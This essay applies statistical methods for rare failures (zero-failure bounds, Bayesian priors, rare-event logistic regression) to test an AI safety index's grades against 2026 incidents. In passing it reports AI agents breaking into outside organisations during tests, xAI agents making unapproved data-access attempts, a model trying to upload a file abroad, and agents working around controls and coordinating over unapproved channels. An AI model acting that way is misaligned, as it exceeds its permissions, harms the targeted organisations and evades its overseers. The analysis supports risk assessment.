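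Some of the events also happened before FLI finished collecting evidence. Anthropic's disclosure covered tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). FLI's reviewers couldn't have used undisclosed events, but a breach in April can't be used to test a forecast made in June, because it had already happened.

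The match also depends on who belongs in the group, and Google is the least certain member. The Daily Caller News Foundation describes an unsanctioned "attempt" to hack a nonprofit with Google's Gemini agents, and an attempt might not count as entry. Without Google, the group would be OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The chance that three developers picked at random would all come from FLI's top four is 4/84, or about 5%.

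The other five developers may have undisclosed cases. Two reports from the autumn describe attempts, though neither is a confirmed entry into an outside organisation's systems. Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data* describes 31 unapproved attempts by two xAI agents to reach a security company's data, all of which the company's software blocked. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports a claim by the AI company Cohere that a model from Alibaba, a competitor, tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. If the label included attempts, xAI and perhaps Alibaba would join the list and the exact match would disappear. Anyone relying on the 1/126 should first check for later disclosures by all five developers and find out whose agents were involved in India.

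### Why the best-graded developers had the break-ins

The obvious explanation is exposure, meaning how much opportunity for failure a developer has. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta may run more agents than the others, and a more capable model can break into more systems. Suppose Developer A runs its agents for 10 million hours in a year and has four break-ins, or 0.4 per million hours. Developer B's agents have ten times the expected rate of break-ins per hour, but it runs them for only 100,000 hours that year. The expected number of break-ins at B is 0.4, so B has about a two-in-three chance of having none.

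Differences in exposure could hide a benefit of good safety processes. If such processes halve the number of break-ins per agent, but the companies that have them run ten times as many agents, those companies will still have five times as many break-ins. Whether to adjust for exposure depends on the question. An insurer covering the whole company cares about the total, while someone judging how carefully a developer works needs the rate.

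Testing a model creates opportunities for break-ins, and it also counts towards the developer's grade. Many of the known break-ins happened while developers were testing or training their models. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026), for example, concerns unauthorised actions by models from both companies during security evaluations. A developer that never tests its models' hacking abilities can't have a break-in during such a test, though its customers may find out about those abilities later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta again have the four highest grades in FLI's risk assessment domain, which gives credit for this testing. So the break-ins match the amount of testing as well as they match the overall grade.

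Developers that look harder for failures find more of them. There is good evidence of this detection bias in medicine. *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) compared how often American hospitals recorded blood clots after surgery.

| Hospitals | Scans for clots per 1,000 patients | Clots recorded per 1,000 patients |
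|---|---|---|
| Quarter that scanned least | 32 | 5.0 |
| Quarter that scanned most | 167 | 13.5 |

Some hospitals may have scanned more because their patients really had more clots, although the clot rates were adjusted for patients' risk. A second finding makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Hospitals with more signs of quality, such as accreditations, gave preventive treatment slightly more often than those with the fewest, but they also recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8). A patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate could easily have avoided the better one.

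The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose two developers each have two break-ins in a year. The first has an 80% chance of noticing each one, and the second has a 10% chance. The first will notice at least one 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²), and the second only 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). If the victims notice nothing, as in India, the two developers will usually get different labels for the same conduct.

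Better detection doesn't explain every case, though. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. At Alibaba, which is rated D-, a company firewall detected the research agent's misbehaviour in training, and researchers published the findings.

A developer must also decide to tell people. The four developers with break-ins all answered FLI's survey, unlike most of the others, so they may be readier to disclose things in general. xAI is a useful comparison because it is an American company with advanced models of its own, which makes low exposure a less convincing explanation of its record. Two of its recent problems came to light through outside security firms. One was the set of blocked attempts. The other was a flaw in Grok Build, a coding agent, that exposed data from thousands of users, according to Engadget's *A Grok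 vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data*. The firm that found the leak says the company didn't respond until it tagged Elon Musk and another official on X. (Security firms have products to sell and choose whom to investigate, so their findings aren't a fair sample either.)

Restricting the label to failures that outsiders discovered would change it considerably. It would then include xAI's data leak and the unsecured DeepSeek database on FLI's list, which outside researchers also found.

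An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the California lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified. If other developers conclude that disclosing break-ins gets them sued, they may disclose fewer in 2027. A drop in disclosures would not, without other evidence, show that safety had improved.

The last possibility is that FLI's grades contain no information about the risk of break-ins. The match can't establish this, because exposure, testing and disclosure could produce it even if the grades were informative. It doesn't support the grades either. I suspect exposure and disclosure explain most of the match, but we can't estimate how much each contributed without knowing how much each developer ran its agents, how many tests it did and how hard it searched its own records.

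### Precursors

When serious failures are rare, raters can also count precursors, which are lesser events that share causes with a failure and happen more often. The nuclear industry has the best-developed method for this. Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has studied reactor events that stopped short of damaging the core. Analysts take whatever went wrong as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too.

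In a simplified, invented example, a plant loses its outside power and one of its two backup generators doesn't start. The core will be damaged only if the second generator also fails (2%) and staff can't restore power in time (5%). The probability of core damage, given what has already happened, is 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000. The programme generally counts an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

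Weighting near misses by how close they came to disaster is much better than counting them equally, because an event one step away should count for more than one five steps away. Analysts also have to specify which failure they are worried about. An agent that leaves its test environment may be a precursor to a catastrophic loss of control, whereas a privacy complaint about a chatbot probably isn't.

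AI developers don't yet have anything like the plant model. For example, how close xAI's 31 blocked attempts came to a serious failure depends on what the agents would have done with the data and on how many customers have software that would block them. Cybernews reports that the feature responsible is on by default, so similar requests may have succeeded at companies without such protection. xAI says the requests came from a built-in feature that checks connected apps in the background, not from a software vulnerability.

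Multiplying probabilities is also riskier for AI. The calculation above assumes that the generator and the staff fail independently. The Los Angeles Times reported that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said capable agents can now work around technical controls and cooperate through unapproved channels. An agent that looks for ways past one safeguard may look for ways past the next, so the chance of both failing could be far higher than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

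Precursor counts are also subject to detection bias, perhaps more than failure counts, because a near miss is easier to overlook or keep quiet about. American nuclear plants must report many kinds of events, and the regulator stations inspectors at them. Until AI developers face similar reporting rules and inspections, a long list of precursors may only mean that a developer keeps good records.

### Incidents inside the score

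A rating can seem to predict failures because the raters already counted those failures in the score. For example, FLI's evidence for xAI's July grade of F in Current Harms included the sexual images that Grok produced in January 2026. Testing the grade against that incident would be partly circular.

The effect on the ranking can be large. The Current Harms domain makes up a sixth of the total score. Without it, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, at around 0.7, based on FLI's published scores. In the index, it is more than 0.2 behind them. The domain also includes benchmarks and other indicators, so the gap can't be attributed to incidents alone.

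Circular scoring can't explain why the top four developers had the break-ins, because it lowers the scores of developers with known incidents. The same four also still rank highest when Current Harms is excluded.

An incident may also help a developer's score, because FLI's indicator for incidents covers the developer's response as well as the harm. A developer that handles a failure openly could gain more from its response than it loses from the failure. This is reasonable if the aim is to encourage good behaviour, but it makes the score harder to interpret as a measure of risk.

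For a fair test, an analyst could drop Current Harms from the July scores and count only failures that happened after June 3. The next edition may well include the summer's break-ins in its evidence. If it does, the analyst can't use them to test that edition's grades.

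## Estimating failure rates from few or no failures

Even a fair test depends on counting failures, and there may be none of the worst kinds. FLI's July list, for example, includes no death caused by a model acting without instructions. Suppose the nine developers go three years without such a death. The simplest estimate of the annual failure rate is then 0 failures in 27 company-years, or zero. But a developer with a 1% chance of such a failure each year would have a 97% chance of going three years without one, so zero is too low an estimate of the risk.

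### The bound after a clean record

If every company-year has the same chance of failure *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance of *n* clean company-years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 27 company-years it works out like this:

| True yearly rate | Chance of 27 clean company-years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 3% | 44% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 0.2% |

A clean record is therefore good evidence against a rate of 20%, but it does little to separate 1% from 3%.

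The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 27, the bound is 10.5% a year. It can be approximated as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who haven't seen a particular disaster in their own patients. The paper gives the rule for *n* above 30, but the result for 27 is still close, at 11.1%.

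The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as company-years without a failure accumulate. FLI's editions so far cover a little over 15 company-years, and 15 without a failure would give a bound of 18%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 company-years without a failure, or about 33 years for nine developers. A single failure would raise the requirement to 473 company-years, or about 53 years.

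Counting tasks instead of years doesn't tighten the bound. Suppose each developer's agents do 10 million tasks a year, so that 27 company-years contain 270 million tasks. The bound is then 3 failures per 270 million tasks. That is a low rate per task, but at 10 million tasks a year the bound is still 3 × 10/270, or about 0.11 failures a year, as before.

A bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several bounds compounds their pessimism. Suppose an insurer covers two kinds of failure, and neither has happened in 27 company-years. The bound on each rate is 10.5%, so adding them gives 21%. But the same record contains no failures of either kind, so the bound on the combined rate is also 10.5%.

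### Pluto and Tasche's method for loans

Banks have a similar problem with loans to governments and other very safe borrowers, which may go years without a default. They still need a default probability for each grade. Pluto and Tasche proposed a solution in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2005). In *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (2023), Grigutis calls it widely used.

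The method assumes that the bank has ranked its grades correctly, so that grade A is no riskier than B, and B is no riskier than C. The bank then calculates the highest default rate that each grade could plausibly have. Since A can't be riskier than B or C, the worst case for A is that all three are equally risky, so the bank pools the borrowers in all three grades to calculate A's bound. For B it pools B and C, and for C it uses C alone. With 100 borrowers in A, 400 in B, 300 in C and no defaults in a year, the 95% upper bounds are 0.37% for A, 0.43% for B and 0.99% for C.

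FLI's July grades also form three groups, each with three developers. After three clean years, the method would give these bounds:

| Group | Company-years in the calculation | 95% bound | 50% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some kind of C | 27 | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Some kind of D | 18 | 15.3% | 3.8% |
| F | 9 | 28.3% | 7.4% |

All three groups have the same record of nine clean company-years. The bound for developers with an F is almost three times the bound for those with a C only because of the assumption about order. Without it, every group would have a bound of 28.3%. If FLI had reversed its ranking, the developers that now have an F would get the 10.5% bound. Assigning the grades at random would also have produced the same three bounds.

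The bounds also depend on the number of developers in each group. Moving one developer from the F group to the D group would leave six company-years in the F group and raise its bound to 39%, even though no developer had failed. The differences between the bounds come entirely from the assumed order and these counts, so they can't validate the grades. Pluto and Tasche thought their method would add little to a check of existing default estimates, which would normally be well below such cautious bounds.

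A failure could at least conflict with the assumed order. If one developer in the C group failed once, that group's bound would rise to 16.4%, above the D group's 15.3%. Pluto and Tasche noticed that this can happen but did not say when a bank should conclude that its ranking is wrong. One failure wouldn't be enough here, because if all nine developers were equally risky, it would have a one-in-three chance of falling in the top group.

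The method is still useful to someone who already has good reason to trust the ranking and needs a cautious estimate for each grade. They would also have to choose a confidence level, and the table shows how much the estimates depend on it. Pluto and Tasche argue for moderate levels, partly because the usual alternative, averaging past default rates, is about as likely to underestimate the risk.

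### Shared causes

The calculations so far treat 27 company-years as 27 separate pieces of evidence. But several developers may go a year without failures for the same reason, for example because nobody has yet found an attack that works on all their models.

Pluto and Tasche show how much this can matter for loans. In a second version of their model, each borrower's fortunes depend partly on the economy, so a year without defaults is less reassuring because a good economy might explain it. With a fairly modest correlation of 12% between the values of borrowers' assets, the 95% bound for grade C rises from 0.99% to 2.78%.

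Suppose that in half of all years, chosen at random, either all nine AI developers fail or none does, and that in other years they fail independently. If each developer's chance of failing is *p* in both kinds of year, the chance of a year with no failures is ½(1 − *p*) + ½(1 − *p*)^9. After three such years, the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 30%, compared with 10.5% if failures were always independent. If the developers always failed together, nine would provide no more information than one, and the bound would be 63%.

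When causes are shared within a year, watching for longer is better than watching more companies. Three developers over nine years also give 27 company-years, but even if all three always failed or survived together, the bound would be 28% instead of 63%. Pluto and Tasche likewise found that having five years of data with no defaults lowered their bound for grade C from 2.78% to 0.37%, assuming that economic conditions in one year were only weakly related to those in the next.

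### Different developers and changing models

Company-years also differ in risk. If eight developers had no risk and the ninth had a 60% chance of failing each year, the chance of three clean years would be 0.4³, or 6.4%, so a clean record wouldn't rule this out at the 95% level. The average annual risk across the nine would be only 6.7%, which is under the 10.5% bound. That bound therefore applies to the industry's average rate and not to each developer, whereas a rating is meant to tell developers apart.

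Risk may also grow as models become more capable. If it doubled every year for every developer, three years without a failure would be compatible with successive annual rates of 4.4%, 8.9% and 17.7%, and the rate in the fourth year would be 35%. An analyst who assumed a constant rate would put the bound for that fourth year at 10.5%.

According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), tests can support a claim about a self-driving car's reliability only if the testers used the same version of the software. Under that rule, an AI developer that replaced its model every six months could never accumulate more than half a failure-free company-year. The rule is probably too strict for judging a whole company, whose staff and security may stay much the same when the model changes. But a clean record with a weak model is clearly worth less as evidence about a strong one.

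### Adding a prior

The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior, meaning beliefs about the failure rate before seeing the record, and then uses the record to update it. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and an average of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *k* failures in *n* company-years, you add *k* to *a* and *n* − *k* to *b*.

An optimist and a pessimist both see the same 27 company-years without a failure. The optimist starts with a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean failure rate of 1%, and the pessimist starts with a Beta(2, 8) prior, which has a mean of 20%.

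| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the record | 1% | 20% |
| Updated distribution | Beta(1, 126) | Beta(2, 35) |
| Estimate after the record | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| 95% chance that the rate is below | 2.3% | 12.5% |
| Chance that the rate is below 1% | 72% | 5% |

The evidence changed the pessimist's estimate a lot and the optimist's very little, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about seven. If a regulator asked whether the failure rate is below 1%, the optimist would say "probably" and the pessimist would say "almost certainly not."

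The prior matters so much because it can outweigh the data. The optimist's prior amounts to starting with every rate equally likely and then seeing 98 failure-free company-years, over three times as many as the real record contains. Even after 299 failure-free company-years, the pessimist would put the 95% bound at 1.5%.

The record can still help in choosing between them, though. The 27 clean company-years had a 79% chance under the optimist's prior and a 6% chance under the pessimist's. Someone who had trusted both equally should now trust the optimist about 14 times as much as the pessimist, which would bring the combined estimate to 1.1%. The record would help far less in choosing between two optimists with estimates of 0.1% and 1%.

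There is more than one neutral prior, so using one does not avoid the argument over which prior to choose. Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate as equally likely, gives an estimate of 3.4% after the same record. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), is also standard and gives 1.8%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that such priors can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have been observed. It argues for being candid rather than conservative, which means using everything you know to form the prior and then reporting the full range of uncertainty.

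### Getting a prior from experts

Most of what we know about AI developers' catastrophic failure rates comes from expert judgment. An analyst can turn that judgment into a prior by asking each expert for two numbers, a median estimate of the yearly rate and a value that the expert is 95% sure the rate is below. Answers of 0.7% and 3% give roughly the optimist's prior, and answers of 18% and 43% give roughly the pessimist's. FLI could send its reviewers these two questions with the grading sheet, although the answers would be guesses about a rate that nobody has observed.

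Experts will disagree, and averaging their estimates equally gives a badly overconfident expert as much weight as a good one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies risk, developed a method that weights experts by their past accuracy. Each expert answers the questions of interest and some test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For every question, they give a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

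The analyst then checks how often the true answers fell inside these ranges. With ten test questions, a well-calibrated expert's ranges should contain about nine of the answers. Suppose one expert's ranges contain nine and another's contain four. Cooke's calibration score is, roughly, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. These two experts would score about 0.68 and 0.002 if the answers fell fairly evenly on either side of their middle values. The analyst multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges were, so that experts gain little from uselessly wide ones. If the two experts' ranges were equally narrow, the first would get over 99% of the weight. The combined prior is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

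Good test questions are hard to find for AI. An analyst could ask experts to predict how many break-ins developers will disclose next quarter, or how often a new model will get past a certain safeguard, and then compare the predictions with what happens. Experts who do well on these questions have shown that they know the field and the limits of their knowledge. It is much less certain that they are any better at estimating the chance of something that has never happened, because none of the test questions can be about that.

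### Proving very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if you start with almost no opinion about a system's failure rate and see it run for *t* hours without failing, you should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. They considered aircraft computers, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have an even chance of running for another billion hours without failing, a system would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one machine. By the same reasoning, if nine AI developers have gone three years without a failure, there is an even chance that at least one will have a failure in the next three, provided the risk stays constant.

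Strong prior beliefs can replace some of the testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one example, a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an assessor wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the assessor must have put the chance at 46% before the test began.

Littlewood and Strigini also consider a company whose development method has met the requirement in all *n* of its past products. If we start from ignorance, the expected chance that the next product will meet it too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, or 92%, which is far too low for an airliner. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Combining a good process with a clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the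 improvement wasn't dramatic.

Readers later took the paper to mean that nobody could ever demonstrate a failure probability below a fixed number, such as 1 in 10,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied that they had never set such a limit, because what can be demonstrated depends on the system and on how much evidence people can collect. For instance, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, although assessors then had to worry about whether the simulation was right. They were more disappointed that, after 20 years, there was still little hard evidence that recommended engineering practices made software more reliable.

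The 1% yearly rate in the AI example is a far weaker requirement than the one for aircraft, but it is still hard to demonstrate because company-years accumulate slowly.

### Conservative Bayesian methods

Few people can honestly specify a complete prior. An engineer might be able to defend a statement such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 0.1%", but not a particular probability distribution over all possible rates. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore considers every prior that fits the engineer's statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

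For the claim that an AI developer's yearly failure rate is below 1%, the worst prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly 0.1% and 10% just above 1%. A clean record would soon rule out a rate of 20%, but a rate just above 1% is much harder to distinguish from an acceptable one. After 27 company-years without a failure, confidence in the claim rises only from 90% to 92%. Reaching 95% takes 83 such company-years, or about nine years for nine developers. Someone who started only 10% sure that the rate was below 0.1% would need 569 company-years without a failure to reach 95%, or about 63 years for nine developers.

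*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) makes the same calculation for self-driving cars. The classical zero-failure formula requires 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that a car is as safe as a human driver. The paper's method, though conservative, requires only 69 million if the assessor starts out 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure.

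They also calculated how much of an old record carries over to a new version of the software, which could help because AI models are constantly replaced. Suppose the first version has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first version needed because the assessor no longer has a strong belief about how safe the new version is in itself.

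Later work found more ways for a clean record to mislead. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for failures that come in clusters and found that, in some cases, a system with no failures deserved less confidence than one with a few. A clean record could come from a system that rarely fails, or from one that tends to stay in whatever state it is in and hasn't yet entered a bad one. A few isolated failures, each followed by a recovery, make the second explanation less likely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records which count failures without giving their type can lead even cautious assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions. An AI developer's record that listed only "one incident" could mislead assessors in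 the same way.

These methods keep an assessor from claiming more than the starting belief supports, but they don't supply that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and using the fraction that turned out to be safe after long use. For AI developers, a good process rating could justify the 90% starting belief only if someone had already shown that developers with good ratings rarely fail.

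## Predicting rare failures from many indicators

An analyst who wants to show that developers with good ratings rarely fail has to connect developers' scores with their later failures. The usual tool is a classifier, a formula that estimates a developer's probability of failure from its indicators. Fitting one would also settle the argument over how to weight the indicators, because the fitted formula would show how much each one matters.

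### The logistic model

The standard classifier for a yes-or-no outcome is logistic regression. Let *p* be a developer's chance of failing in the coming year, and let *x*₁ to *x*₃₇ be its scores on the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute index. The model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + … + *β*₃₇*x*₃₇

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of failure, *p*/(1 − *p*). A 2% chance of failure, for example, is odds of 1 to 49. On the right, the intercept *β*₀ is the log odds for a developer that scores zero on every indicator, and each other *β* is a coefficient, the weight on one indicator. Adding 1 to an indicator multiplies the odds by e^*β*. Working in log odds keeps *p* between 0 and 1 however extreme the scores are.

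In an invented example with two yes-or-no indicators, the intercept is −3.0, outside testing before release has a coefficient of −0.7, and enforcing non-disparagement agreements has a coefficient of +0.9. A developer that does neither has a 4.7% chance of failure. Outside testing alone roughly halves the odds, lowering the chance to 2.4%. Enforcing the agreements alone raises it to 10.9%, and a developer that does both has a 5.7% chance.

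The coefficients are unknown, so an analyst estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed failures and non-failures most probable.

### A perfect fit to any history

With nine developers, each of which either fails or doesn't, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns of failure. A model with 37 indicators can reproduce every one of them. For any pattern, it can assign log odds of +5 (a 99.3% chance of failure) to the developers that failed and −5 (0.7%) to the rest. Finding the coefficients that do this means solving nine equations, one per developer, in 38 unknowns (the 37 coefficients and the intercept). The equations have a solution as long as no developer's scores are an exact weighted average of the others', with negative weights allowed.

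So a perfect fit is no evidence that the indicators predict failure, because 37 random numbers per company would fit the failures just as well. The solution also isn't unique, because there are 29 more unknowns than equations. An analyst could choose a solution that gives a tenth developer almost any probability of failure and still fits the first nine perfectly.

Using FLI's six domain grades in place of the 37 indicators barely helps:

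| Number of predictors | Patterns a linear rule can reproduce, out of 512 |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 512 |
| 6 | 494 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 2 | 74 |
| 1 | 18 |

Adding more years of data helps only slowly. If scores change from year to year, a linear rule using 37 indicators can still reproduce all 134 million possible patterns of failure across 27 company-years. Even with 76 company-years, such a rule can reproduce exactly half of all possible patterns.

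Estimation also fails when the predictors split the outcomes perfectly, which statisticians call separation. Suppose the only predictor of the 2026 break-ins is a developer's total score in the July index. The four developers with known break-ins by late September had the four highest scores, so any cut-off between Z.ai's 0.88 and Meta's 1.32 separates them from the other five. With the cut-off at 1.10, the model gives Meta a 90% chance of a break-in if the coefficient is 10, and 98.8% if it is 20. Meta did have break-ins, so 20 fits better than 10, and 40 fits better still. The likelihood keeps rising as the coefficient grows, so no finite coefficient maximizes it. Software gives a warning or reports the huge coefficient at which it happened to stop.

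The direction of the fit is also absurd, since it implies that a developer with a good grade will almost certainly have a break-in. Differences in exposure to attacks and in disclosure of break-ins are more likely explanations, but the model includes neither.

### How many failures it would take

Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, argues that the difficulty comes from having few cases of the rarer outcome, not from rarity itself. At an event rate of 2%, he considers 20 events in a sample of 1,000 a problem, 200 in 10,000 possibly fine, and 2,000 in 100,000 clearly fine.

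At a 2% annual failure rate per developer, nine developers would take 111 years to produce 20 failures and about 1,100 years to produce 200. Better statistics can't make up for so little data, so the available remedies also rely on assumptions, which differ from one remedy to another.

### King and Zeng's two corrections

Political scientists have a similar problem with wars, because few of the pairs of countries that could fight in a given year do. King and Zeng (2001) warn in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* that ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of such events, and they propose two corrections for different problems.

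One is for samples that an analyst has deliberately enriched with failures. Suppose an industry has 1,000 company-years on record, with 20 failures. Scoring all 1,000 would be expensive, so the analyst scores the 20 failures and a random 20 of the 980 others. The odds of failure are 1 to 1 in this sample and 1 to 49 in the industry. If the choice of the 20 survivors had nothing to do with their indicators, the sampling has multiplied every kind of company's odds by the same 49. The coefficients on the indicators are then still right on average, and only the intercept is too high, by ln 49. In general:

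corrected *β*₀ = fitted *β*₀ − ln[ ((1 − *τ*)/*τ*) × (*ȳ*/(1 − *ȳ*)) ]

Here *τ* is the true base rate and *ȳ* is the share of failures in the sample. With *τ* = 2% and *ȳ* = 50%, the correction is ln 49, or 3.89. It lowers a company's predicted probability of failure from 50% to 2%, or from 90% to 16%. Count Bayesie's *Prior Probability in Logistic Regression* describes this correction as updating a prior, because the share of failures in the sample acts as the model's prior for failure.

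The formula requires the base rate, *τ*, which nobody knows for AI developers. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, lets users enter a range instead. If the base rate could be anywhere from 1% to 10%, the company with an estimated risk of 90% in the enriched sample has a true risk between 8% and 50%, which is a wider range than an insurer would want.

The other correction is for small samples. In the simplest model, with an intercept and no indicators, the estimated log odds are off by about (*p* − 0.5)/(*np*(1 − *p*)) on average, where *n* is the number of company-years. For *p* = 2% and *n* = 100, that is −0.24, which makes the odds about a fifth too low. The standard error is 0.71, so the correction removes an error much smaller than the remaining uncertainty, and it doesn't fix separation.

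### Firth's penalty

David Firth's method deals with separation by adding a term to the log-likelihood. The term is half the logarithm of the determinant of the information matrix, which measures how much information the data contain about the coefficients. It falls without limit as the coefficients grow toward infinity, so the estimates stay finite. Adding this term is equivalent to using the Jeffreys prior. The lecture notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* report results by Leitgöb in which King and Zeng's method overcorrects somewhat in samples below 200, while Firth's estimates seem unbiased even with very few events.

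When the only predictor is a yes-or-no indicator, Firth's method is the same as adding half a case to each cell of a two-by-two table. Try it on the break-ins, with "in the top four" as the indicator:

| | Break-in | No known break-in | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top four | 4 + 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 | 90% |
| Other five | 0 + 0.5 | 5 + 0.5 | 8% |

With the penalty, a high grade multiplies the estimated odds of a break-in by 99 instead of by infinity. The estimate is now finite, but it is still very large, and the penalty does not supply the missing explanations.

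Firth's method also pulls predictions towards 50%, because half of the cases it adds are failures. For 27 company-years with no failures, a model with no indicators again gives the Jeffreys estimate of 1.8% a year. If the model instead gives each of the nine developers its own rate, each developer has three years without failures plus the added cases, and the estimate becomes 0.5/4, or 12.5%. The estimated risk from the same record is seven times as high because the model has more parameters. Analysts can shift the intercept afterwards so that the average prediction matches the observed rate, but here the observed rate is zero, so every prediction would become zero.

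Firth's method can't be used with 37 indicators and nine developers. The information matrix is 38 by 38 but has at most nine independent rows, so its determinant is zero whatever the coefficients are, and the logarithm in the method's penalty term is undefined. The analyst has to reduce the number of indicators before applying the method.

### Choosing fewer indicators

An analyst who keeps only two or three indicators assumes that the rest don't matter or that those few are proxies for them. Weighting all the indicators equally reduces them further, to a single number. Either approach can be reasonable, provided the analyst chooses it before seeing which developers failed.

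Choosing an indicator after a failure has happened is another way of overfitting. Suppose one developer out of nine fails, and an analyst looks through 37 indicators for a warning sign. If every indicator ranks the developers independently and at random, each still has a one-in-nine chance of ranking the failed developer last. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (8/9)³⁷, or 99%. A journalist or consultant will therefore nearly always find some practice on which the failed developer ranked last.

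### Borrowing from other industries

A hierarchical model supplements an industry's scarce failure data with data from other industries. It gives each industry its own coefficient for, for example, outside audits, and treats these coefficients as draws from a common distribution. The fewer failures an industry has had, the more the model pulls its estimate away from the value its own data would give and toward the average of the other industries.

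Suppose that across other industries audits halve the odds of failure, a coefficient of −0.7, and that the true coefficient varies between industries with a standard deviation of 0.3. The scanty AI data suggest +1.0, with a standard error of 2. The model weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty, which is 11.1 for the other industries and 0.25 for AI:

(11.1 × (−0.7) + 0.25 × 1.0) / (11.1 + 0.25) = −0.66

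So audits multiply an AI developer's odds of failure by 0.52. Nearly all of that estimate comes from the other industries. If effects vary between industries with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.3, the two sources get equal weight and the estimate becomes +0.15, which means audits slightly raise the odds.

Whether the answer is positive or negative therefore depends on how much industries differ and on the assumption that AI is one more industry of the same kind. With data on enough other industries, an analyst can estimate how much they differ, but whether AI is like them is a judgment. The method also needs indicators that exist in other industries. Those industries have audits and whistleblower protections, but none has a record of what happens to companies that set thresholds for dangerous model capabilities.

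### Copied and invented failures

Oversampling, a popular machine learning method for handling rare outcomes, looks easier than any of these. It copies the rare cases until the two outcomes are about equally common. A variant creates synthetic cases by mixing the scores of real ones, so that two failed developers yield an imaginary third with scores halfway between theirs.

Suppose a dataset of 1,000 company-years contains 20 failures, and each failure is repeated so that it appears 49 times. The data then contain 980 failures and 980 non-failures, and a company with a true risk of 2% gets a predicted risk of around 50%. The intercept formula can correct these predictions, but then the copying has achieved nothing. Standard errors also come out about five times too small, because the software treats the copies as separate failures. *The Harm of Class Imbalance Corrections for Risk Prediction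 Models* (van den Goorbergh et al., 2022) found that such corrections damaged the calibration of clinical models without making them better at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients.

People use oversampling because a model fitted to data with 2% failures rarely predicts a probability above 50%, so a 50% cut-off flags almost no one. Lowering the cut-off solves this without oversampling. If one of the nine AI developers had failed, oversampling would turn it into eight identical companies to match the eight that hadn't, and the model would learn to recognise that one company.

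### Meehl and Rosen's base-rate problem

Suppose that somebody overcame all this and built a classifier that works. It catches 80% of failures and clears 90% of non-failures. In 1,000 company-years at a 2% base rate, it would do this:

| | Fails | Doesn't fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Cleared | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 flagged company-years, or 14%, end in failure. False alarms outnumber correct flags because non-failures are 49 times as common as failures. A regulator applying this classifier to nine developers would flag about one a year, and a flag would be correct about once every seven years.

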